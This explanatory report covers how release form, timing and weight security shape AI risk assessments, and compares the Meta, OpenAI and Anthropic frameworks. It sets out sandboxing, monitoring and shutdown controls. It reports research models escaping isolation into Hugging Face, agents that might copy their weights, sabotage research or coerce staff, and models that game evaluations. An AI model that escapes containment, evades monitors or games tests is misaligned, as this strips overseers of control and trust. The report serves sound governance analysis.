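# How release decisions and security practices change the assessed risk of AI models

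## What is assessed, and which safeguards apply at each stage

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. For the most capable models, the assessor (the developer, a government institute or an outside reviewer) looks mainly at catastrophes, such as an epidemic started with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or a model that escapes its operators' control. Harm can come from users who misuse the model, thieves who steal it, or the model's own unauthorized actions.

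A risk assessment covers both the model and the way it is released and secured. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The harm a model could cause therefore also depends on who has the file, who can send the model requests, which tools and networks it can reach, and how hard the file is to steal. The developer determines most of these conditions by deciding when, in what form and to whom to release the model, and how much to spend on security. Two assessors can agree about what a model is able to do and still rate its risk very differently if one assumes it will be offered as a product with filters and the other assumes its weights will be available on the internet.

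*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well the long-established vocabulary of safety engineering fits advanced AI. It adopts the definition of risk in the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is based on the probability and severity of harm to people. It gives this definition priority over the wider one in ISO 31000, a general management standard, under which risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The choice matters for release decisions because the wider definition would count a possible three-month launch delay as a risk, even though the delay would endanger nobody.

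### One model, three offers

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Its developer could offer it to a dozen security firms whose identity and business it has checked, to all paying subscribers, or to anyone as a download. The security firms and subscribers would use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines, so the developer could filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Offering it as a download would make it an open-weight model, which anyone with a copy could run wherever they liked.

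The hazard, meaning the potential source of harm, is the model's ability to write attacks. The hazard is the same in all three offers, and so is the inherent risk, which is the risk the model would pose with no safeguards applied. Suppose, as an invented figure, that this risk is a 4% chance per year of the model serving as the tool in a catastrophic attack.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the assessor has accounted for safeguards, access limits and security. It differs between the offers, and might be 0.1% for the security firms, 0.5% for the subscribers and 3.9% for the download. The download has the highest figure because a person who holds the weights can train the model's refusals away, so the refusals delay a determined attacker only a little.

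Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools, so assessors have to study what attackers can already use. Suppose attackers have only older tools, and the yearly chance of a particular kind of attack is 0.3%. Making a new model available for download might raise that chance to 4%, an increase of 3.7 percentage points. If another developer had published a nearly equal model a month earlier, the chance might already be 3.8%. The same release would then add only 0.2 points, because most attackers would just be switching models.

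The risk from the download is 4%, 3.9% or 0.2 points, depending on whether the assessor means inherent, residual or marginal risk, and an assessor who writes "low risk" without saying which has told the reader very little. Inherent risk is relevant to deciding how strong the safeguards must be, or what would happen if they failed. Residual risk is most relevant to deciding whether to go ahead with a particular release. Marginal risk is relevant to whether holding back would do any good, but it has a weakness as a decision rule because, if every developer measures its model against the latest one already available for download, each addition can be small while the total climbs.

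Developers use various names for these quantities. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a process in which assessors typically test a model before safety mitigations are applied, assign a risk level based on the results, and then judge the residual risk with the mitigations in place. The rating before mitigation is close to inherent risk, but it depends partly on the release plan because Meta considers what the model could do without mitigations "across plausible development and deployment contexts".

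Meta's nearest equivalent to marginal risk is a criterion called "net new", which it applies to catastrophes rather than individual models. The framework covers a catastrophe only if people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. The baseline is a world in which attackers have no general-purpose AI. A model that adds nothing to what people can already do with a rival's published weights therefore has a marginal risk near zero, but it can still contribute to a net new outcome.

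The difference between inherent and residual risk has already affected release decisions. According to the second International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Accepting those decisions means trusting the safeguards, because the tests had not ruled out the risk.

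### Forms of release, timing and reversal

Meta distinguishes five kinds of planned deployment: internal, limited, controlled, closed and open. Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model. Limited deployment ordinarily means giving access to a small group of chosen outsiders, such as the security firms in the example. Meta defines controlled deployment as releasing the model to a set percentage of a product's users before it becomes broadly available, for instance in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users. In a closed release, the developer opens a hosted model to customers generally but keeps the weights, while in an open release it publishes them.

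Limited and controlled deployment both restrict how many people can use a model, but they select users differently. In a limited deployment, the developer chooses users based on who they are. A controlled deployment gives access to a percentage of ordinary users without screening them, so it will include ill-intentioned people in roughly the usual proportion. An assessor could easily overlook this difference and put both on the same level.

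A developer decides when to release a model as well as how. It can delay any of these forms of release, or move through several in order with a check before each step, which is called staged release. Waiting lowers the residual risk if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards, or if software makers use it to fix the flaws that the model can find. Even if nobody uses the time this way, the marginal risk can fall if a competitor releases a comparable model in the meantime.

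Delaying a public release does much less to reduce dangers inside the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists what AI agents in internal use could attempt: sabotaging further AI research, copying their own weights off the company's hardware, and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, too early for a test just before public release to catch it. Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come more often from hostile use of closed or open releases, while loss of control may be about equally probable in any deployment, including internal use. Meta bases this judgement on threat modelling, which it describes as still young in this area. If the judgement is right, a company that postpones a launch but keeps using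 the model internally has reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders while leaving the risk of unauthorized action by the model roughly unchanged.

A developer can reverse some of these decisions. It can close a security firm's account, end an A/B test, tighten a filter or withdraw a hosted model. It cannot recall published weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using their copy. The order of release therefore matters, since a developer can move from hosted access to published weights but not back. Meta treats the move from closed to open release as a change that calls for an updated risk report.

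Even hosted release can have permanent effects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes how an outsider can collect a hosted model's answers without permission and train a second model on them. The second model gains similar abilities but none of the original's safeguards. Closing the outsider's account afterwards stops further copying but leaves the second model as capable as before. Internal use can also have permanent effects, for example when a model sends confidential data to an outside address.

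### Safeguards from training to download

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides a model's path to public release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI uses four layers of protection against catastrophe throughout, but changes how much it relies on each one from stage to stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in its report on the post, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), said that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

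OpenAI's safeguards have four layers. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking uses separate software to check requests or actions and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring checks for abnormal behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or at least raise an alarm.

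Account checks and weight security also matter for release decisions. Account checks establish who a user is and what they want the model for. People who pass can be given looser restrictions than the public, an arrangement called trusted access. OpenAI runs trusted access programmes for cyber defenders (Daybreak) and life scientists (Rosalind). Weight security protects the model's weights from theft. Meta applies stricter access controls to the weights of models with higher risk levels.

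OpenAI's scheme ends with external deployment and has no stage for published weights, so the bottom row of the table below is inferred from what a person who holds the weights can do. The row for limited release combines OpenAI's external stage with its trusted-access programmes. "Main" marks a safeguard that provides much of the protection at that stage, and "gone" marks one that is lost when the weights are published.

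| Stage | Aligned behaviour | Sandboxing | Blocking | Monitoring | Account checks | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Too uncertain to rely on alone | Main: no internet connection | Secondary | Main: all model output | Staff only | Essential |
| Internal use | Main | Looser: internet and company systems within reach | Main | Main: all model output | Staff only | Essential |
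| Limited release | Main | Varies with the product | Looser for trusted users | Main | Main | Essential |
| General hosted release | Main | Varies with the product | Main | Main: includes investigation after the fact | Ordinary sign-up | Essential |
| Published weights | Comes with the file, but the holder can remove it | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone: nothing left to steal |

During research, OpenAI relies on containment. According to 日本時事新聞, its reasons are that the model has not yet finished the safety training and review required for release, that researchers sometimes run far larger set-ups than the public does (10,000 agents at once, in an attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics), and that training involves a huge number of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection and behind three barriers: a sandbox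 that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its own strongest models search for ways to escape.

In July 2026, OpenAI's research models escaped their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI now monitors all output from frontier models in research. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job. A central switch called the Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no shut-off of its own.

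OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that the result may not match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, says OpenAI acknowledges that these demands slow its releases.

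A model loses much of its isolation when OpenAI's employees start using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past work with Codex, its programming assistant. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. During internal use, classifiers against cyber and biological misuse run in the same configuration as for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally also accept a program that reviews its actions and sends risky-looking ones back to them, and monitoring concentrates on data leaving the company, 日本時事新聞 reports.

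From this point on, safety depends heavily on aligned behaviour, which is hard to measure. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet, so researchers rely on proxies in narrower settings. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the evaluation itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Test scores can therefore help to rank models even if they give a poor estimate of how often any one model will misbehave.

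General release exposes the model to users who set out to make it do harm. Before release, OpenAI adds more evaluations and automated attacks on its own safeguards, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, its investigators look for misuse across several accounts, with help from AI agents. A person who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests across accounts might get each one past a filter, and the pattern may show only when someone compares the accounts.

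All of these layers except aligned behaviour depend on the developer's control of the machines. A misuse classifier is a separate program that anyone who downloads the model can leave out. The developer has no logs of what happens on other people's computers and no accounts to close. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A hospital that downloads a model can build its own sandbox and filters, and probably will, but an assessor can't assume that attackers will do the same.

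Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them to everyone the thief shares them with. Suppose that the 0.5% risk for subscribers in the earlier example assumed perfect security, and that there is a 5% chance of a theft after which the weights spread freely. The residual risk is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3.9%, or about 0.67%, which is a third higher even though the model and its filters are the same. This calculation is crude, because a thief might keep the weights secret or be more dangerous than the average downloader, but it shows why a risk assessment should cover weight security even if the developer never intends to publish the model.

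### Where release and security enter the assessment

Release and security choices affect an assessment through its threat model, its test conditions and its final rating. The threat model is the assessor's account of who could cause which harm with the model, and how. The threat model for the security firms in the example might include a dishonest employee and a thief who gets into a firm's account. The one for the download has to include anyone with enough computing power, and people who retrain the model before they use it. The one for internal use should include the model itself. Meta records the planned form of deployment at the start of its process, before it chooses any tests.

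Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A list of attackers is also not enough to assess risk. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Examples include whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when an alarm goes off. An outsider who receives only the model cannot examine these procedures and controls.

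Test conditions include the model version, the tools available to it, the test date and whether the safeguards are running. Tests with safeguards such as refusals and classifiers disabled provide evidence about inherent risk, while tests of the product as customers will get it provide evidence about residual risk. Meta designs its evaluations around the planned deployment and considers how users might enhance the model's abilities. A result for one form of release may therefore not apply to another. For example, if the assessor of a subscription service never tried retraining the model, the results provide little evidence about the risk of a downloadable version.

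The timing of a test also affects what it can detect. Until recently, outside reviewers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research points out that a test at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test at any stage can miss a dangerous ability.

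In the final rating, the assessor credits the safeguards and arrives at the residual risk. At this stage, Meta asks whether its mitigations have reduced the risk to a level that suits how it will deploy the model, and a senior officer then approves the release, demands more work or asks for further tests. Because safeguards can enter at each of these stages, an assessor can easily count one twice. For example, an assessor might leave anonymous attackers out of the threat model because the developer checks accounts, run the tests with the filters on, and then lower the final rating because of the same checks and filters. An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and report the result of a safeguards-off test as the risk of the finished product. With the invented figures from the example, that would put the subscription service at 4% instead of 0.5%.

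## What the written frameworks tell assessors to count

The largest AI developers write and publish their own frameworks for assessing and controlling catastrophic risk, and they revise them often. Each framework covers certain kinds of harm and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or security. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all consider how and when a model is released and how secure its weights are, but they do so at different points in the assessment, so the same model could receive quite different risk assessments under the three frameworks.

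### Meta's procedure from plan to report

Under its current framework, adopted in April 2026, Meta starts by recording a new model's planned deployment, what it expects the model to be able to do, and how much computing power training will take. It also chooses comparable models, including other companies', and tests them as a baseline.

Assessors test the new model before mitigation to find out whether it could contribute to a threat scenario, which is a described route to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill succeeds at complex biological laboratory work. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to rate the model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". They rate it "high" if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, which means that the model would be a material factor in the outcome.

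The release plan affects this rating before assessors count any safeguards. For cyberattacks, Meta tests the bare model if only its own staff will use it. It adds tools and supporting software if customers will use the model through a hosted service, and it also retrains the model to bring out more of its abilities if it plans to publish the weights. The tests begin with simple hacking exercises, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, the rating is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats the model as high risk until it has finished harder tests. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 68% with good tools and 79% after retraining. The hosted version would be rated moderate and need no further tests of this kind, while the downloadable version would provisionally be rated high risk.

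If a model is rated high risk, Meta must tighten access to its weights, protect them from theft and tampering, and delay deployment until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A critical rating brings similar duties and extends them to development. Oddly, Meta must protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to high-risk models.

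To judge the residual risk, Meta attacks its own safeguards in ways that match the planned release. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send requests and use the best known methods for getting past refusals. For published weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. If Meta doesn't plan to publish the weights, the assessors may take into account that fewer people will have access and that security measures keep others out. Weight security, one of the duties that the first rating triggers, can therefore also lower the final rating.

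Meta gives an example of the results it would accept on BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical collection of adversarial attacks. The 40% threshold is low if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of succeeding, about 94% of attackers would get an unsafe answer within three attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Meta also calls the figures illustrative and may set stricter ones for more capable models. Even so, outsiders can dispute specific figures more easily than phrases such as "sufficient mitigations".

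One of the same two executives makes the deployment decision. Meta then publishes a preparedness report for each closed or open release, covering its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for the decision. It updates the report after a major incident or when it moves a model from closed to open release.

### When "critical" depends on the safeguards

Meta describes its ratings as assessments of risk before mitigation, but its definition of "critical" doesn't quite fit that description. A model can be rated critical because continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance during training. This is a judgement about the model and the work on it. A model can also be rated critical because deploying it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Assessors have to consider the mitigations before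 they can make that second judgement.

Suppose the model that writes attacks on software would be an essential factor in an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out. If Meta planned to offer it to a dozen security firms and could rely on account checks and filters, the model would be high risk. If Meta planned to offer it as a download, the filters would be useless and the model would be critical. The ratings differ because of the safeguards, although neither is supposed to include them.

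The rule for critical models has a related problem. Meta may deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level, but a model rated critical because of its deployment plan has that rating because safeguards can't control the risk under that plan. Meta could comply by choosing a different kind of release or inventing better safeguards, but the model would then no longer meet this part of the definition of critical. For loss of control, Meta also uses safety cases to help decide between high and critical, and an argument that a model is safe enough will often include the controls around it.

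The most charitable reading is that the first rating is provisional and that Meta may raise it to critical after considering possible safeguards. This procedure would be workable and would explain why the framework refers to the "proposed deployment context". But it would also mean that Meta uses "critical" both for a model that is dangerous to develop and for a release plan that nobody can make safe. Readers who see the word in a preparedness report need to know which meaning applies before they compare the rating with another company's.

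### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates capabilities from safeguards more fully. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how particular protections would prevent particular harms in a planned deployment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The framework's capability levels don't depend on whether OpenAI can mitigate the danger. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

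The release method still affects the capability rating, because OpenAI adapts its tests to the access that attackers will have. For example, it retrains the model as part of testing if it intends to release the weights. It also tests a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If they do, a provider that hosts the model can change its filters, but this is no longer possible once the weights are public. When OpenAI decides to publish an existing model's weights or let customers retrain it, it repeats the process if the old reports no longer fit.

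In the Safeguards Report, limited access can itself count as a protection. One argument that OpenAI accepts is "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that creates the risk. The report must also estimate the residual risk. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards barely specify the level of assurance OpenAI requires, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two honest committees could disagree widely about when safeguards meet it.

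OpenAI also requires safeguards at different stages. A model with High capability needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, but it needs security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. If the High capability is in cybersecurity, the model needs further safeguards before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break through sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Postponing a launch can therefore delay some safeguards, but not the security controls against theft or the safeguards for a Critical model.

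Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models on a given date, plus internal models whose risks of sabotage or of automating research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Anthropic therefore assesses many models together at intervals, while Meta and OpenAI mostly assess one deployment at a time. To avoid long gaps, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has analysed publicly.

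Anthropic sets four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research and development. The sabotage threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting independently and covertly. A model could cross it without further training if staff give it more access.

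Under Anthropic's misuse standard for both weapons thresholds, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. For help with new weapons, Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

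SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to propose policies for detecting such threats early. The existing protections, called ASL-3, include misuse classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report flaws, and security measures. An assessor could find that Anthropic had carried out its own plans but was still below the level it recommends.

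| Question | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company assess? | A model with a planned deployment | The model's abilities, then the safeguards for a planned deployment | Its public models and riskier internal ones on a given date |
| Where does the release method count? | In the tests, the rating and the residual risk | In the tests and the Safeguards Report | In the argument about what users could do |
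| Where does theft count? | In weight protection and the residual risk | In security controls from development onwards | In the misuse argument for both weapons thresholds |
| How does internal use count? | It can make a model critical | It requires extra safeguards at High cyber capability | One threshold depends on staff reliance and access |
| What prompts a fresh look? | A major incident, or publication of a hosted model's weights | A significant change in deployment, such as releasing weights | A date in the calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |

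Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan and submits it to internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company plans from 2025. As at OpenAI, tests start a process and a committee inside the company decides whether the response is good enough.

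European rules deal with release and theft more directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists sources of systemic risk, including release and distribution strategies and a model's vulnerability to exfiltration (the theft of its weights) and to the removal of its guardrails. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to treat its release plan as a possible source of risk, as well as a setting in which to test the model.

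In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's older framework remains the foundation and goes further than the law requires. Someone who read only the newer document could miss the safeguards that the older one requires for a Critical model during development.

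### When a rival has released something similar

A competitor's release can make a model look less capable by changing the baseline, the state of the world that assessors compare the model with. The developers have partly prevented this by choosing baselines that a new release in 2026 cannot change. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Meta leaves general-purpose AI out of its baseline.

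A rival's release can reduce the safeguards that a developer requires. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under a clause on marginal risk if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

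The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak when the rival has hardly any safeguards. If the rival has published its weights and anyone can train the refusals away, OpenAI could weaken the filters on a similar hosted model and still be more protective than the rival. It could also more easily argue that the total risk had barely changed, since attackers could already use the rival's model. A third company could then apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's lower standard.

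Competitors also have a less conspicuous influence, because the Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to make a public acknowledgement is in the clause on adjusting safeguards, and it is unclear how much the group could allow for rivals in its ordinary judgement before that duty applied.

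Anthropic requires more explanation for such arguments. Its Risk Reports must describe the absolute risk that remains after mitigation, even if Anthropic thinks it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic cites its small contribution as a reason to continue, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic can still go ahead under these rules, but they make it harder to present a small marginal risk as a low absolute risk.

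### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic would have to stop, regardless of what other companies did.

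Anthropic (2026) dropped this unconditional commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February. In the current text, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

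The argument depends on what a pause would achieve. A company that stops alone may have little effect on misuse if its rivals' models are nearly as capable. But stopping removes the risk that the company's next model will escape or that someone will steal its weights, and it might make a wider agreement easier to reach. How these effects compare is an empirical question, and Anthropic's answer relies heavily on its belief that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

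Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, is that strict commitments put pressure on staff to understate what models could do. If a finding of "dangerous" automatically stops a company's most important project, everyone involved has a motive to read unclear test results as "not dangerous yet". A softer rule might produce more candid assessments, but the staff still work for a company that wants to release its models, so much of the pressure remains. Outsiders, meanwhile, have lost a clear promise to hold the company to. Independent assessors would be a more direct remedy, because their jobs wouldn't depend on the result.

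Anthropic still commits to delay in two circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds them. "Highly capable" means the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so neither commitment applies to a model that is dangerous only because it could help build a biological weapon.

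The commitments also leave out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but this is a statement of intent rather than a rule.

Other developers have moved in a similar direction. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and listed conditions for halting development and deployment among their shared features. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, set "Stop" as the measure for a critical-risk model and "Do not release" for a high-risk one. In April 2026, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

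OpenAI's 2025 framework kept a rule that if a model reaches Critical capability, further development must stop until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 7 August 2026 it determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability, and eleven days later Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

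By then OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some Astra training met new, stricter security standards, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused until OpenAI had upgraded their environments. Whether this satisfied the halting rule depends on whether the new standards count as the Critical standard that OpenAI had promised to specify. The episode suggests that such a rule is hard to apply if the developer writes the necessary standard only after a model seems to need it.

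### How wording and omissions change a rating

Meta's revision made the consequences of its upper ratings less severe, but it also made those ratings easier to reach. The main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. The new standard is whether the model would "substantially contribute", which only requires it to be a material factor. A model that gives real help to attackers who could manage without it may have fallen short of the old standard but would meet the new one. If Meta's models start to receive higher ratings, they won't necessarily have become more dangerous.

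Anthropic has found its threshold for automated AI research particularly hard to define. One way to cross it is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to the automation of research. Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a measure called effective scale by 9 each year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

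Version 3.4, from July 2026, settled that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only prevent a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have fallen to a factor of 3 a year without these tools, and that the tools keep it at 9. Two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9, so the tools have doubled the speed of research compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic does not count this because overall progress is no faster than before. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and here the trend might simply continue. The choice is defensible, but it has practical consequences, because the commitments to delay and the strictest requirement for outside review both depend on this threshold.

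A company can also narrow the list of attackers it must defend against. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons risk at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a general way to bypass the safeguards than through theft. An assessor checking Anthropic against its security standard in April and again in June would have applied two different tests, even if the company's security had not changed.

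OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in April 2025, saying they played no part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, concedes that these levels triggered no action but says they gave people a useful scale for thinking about how close a model was to real danger. With only two levels left, a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it, and readers have to look for the difference in the test scores.

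Which dangers a framework covers matters even more. Anthropic has no threshold at which offensive cyber capability requires stronger safeguards. Its 2024 policy said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, but the four thresholds in version 3.4 still do not include them. The model that writes attacks on software could be High under OpenAI's framework and high risk under Meta's without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic may still discuss such a model in its Risk Reports, which must cover the four thresholds but can cover more, and it has other policies on misuse.

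OpenAI's framework has different gaps. If a model speeds up AI research as much as giving every researcher a capable assistant would, the only specific safeguards the framework lists are security controls. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for further research. None of the three frameworks defines any threshold as a probability of catastrophe, so a reader cannot add up the ratings or check them against the 4% and 0.5% in the earlier example.

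Outside reviewers might catch some of these problems. Anthropic intends to make public external review of its Risk Reports a regular practice. It requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic could pass that check with a badly reasoned Risk Report, because the check does not cover the report's substance.

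### Safety cases for training runs

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to rely less on fixed lists of controls and more on written arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such arguments, called safety cases, to safety-critical industries. A safety case covers only a stated setting, so an argument for hosted release does not apply to published weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, so that a company would have to justify training a system as well as releasing it.

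In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would move the main assessment from launch to training. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Including these investigations makes sense because an earlier incident may have disproved an assumption in the safety argument. By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced a safety case process and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

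A safety case for training a model to find software flaws might claim that the run will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. The developer could support this claim by arguing that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the run in time. The evidence might come from simulated escapes, tests of how many planted violations the monitors miss, and timed drills. After the Hugging Face incident, no careful reviewer would accept the sandbox as sufficient on its own, so the developer would also have to show what happens if it fails.

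OpenAI's new monitoring rules provide some of the detail that such an argument needs. According to Help Net Security, automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A safety case would have to explain why the model could not do serious damage in that hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

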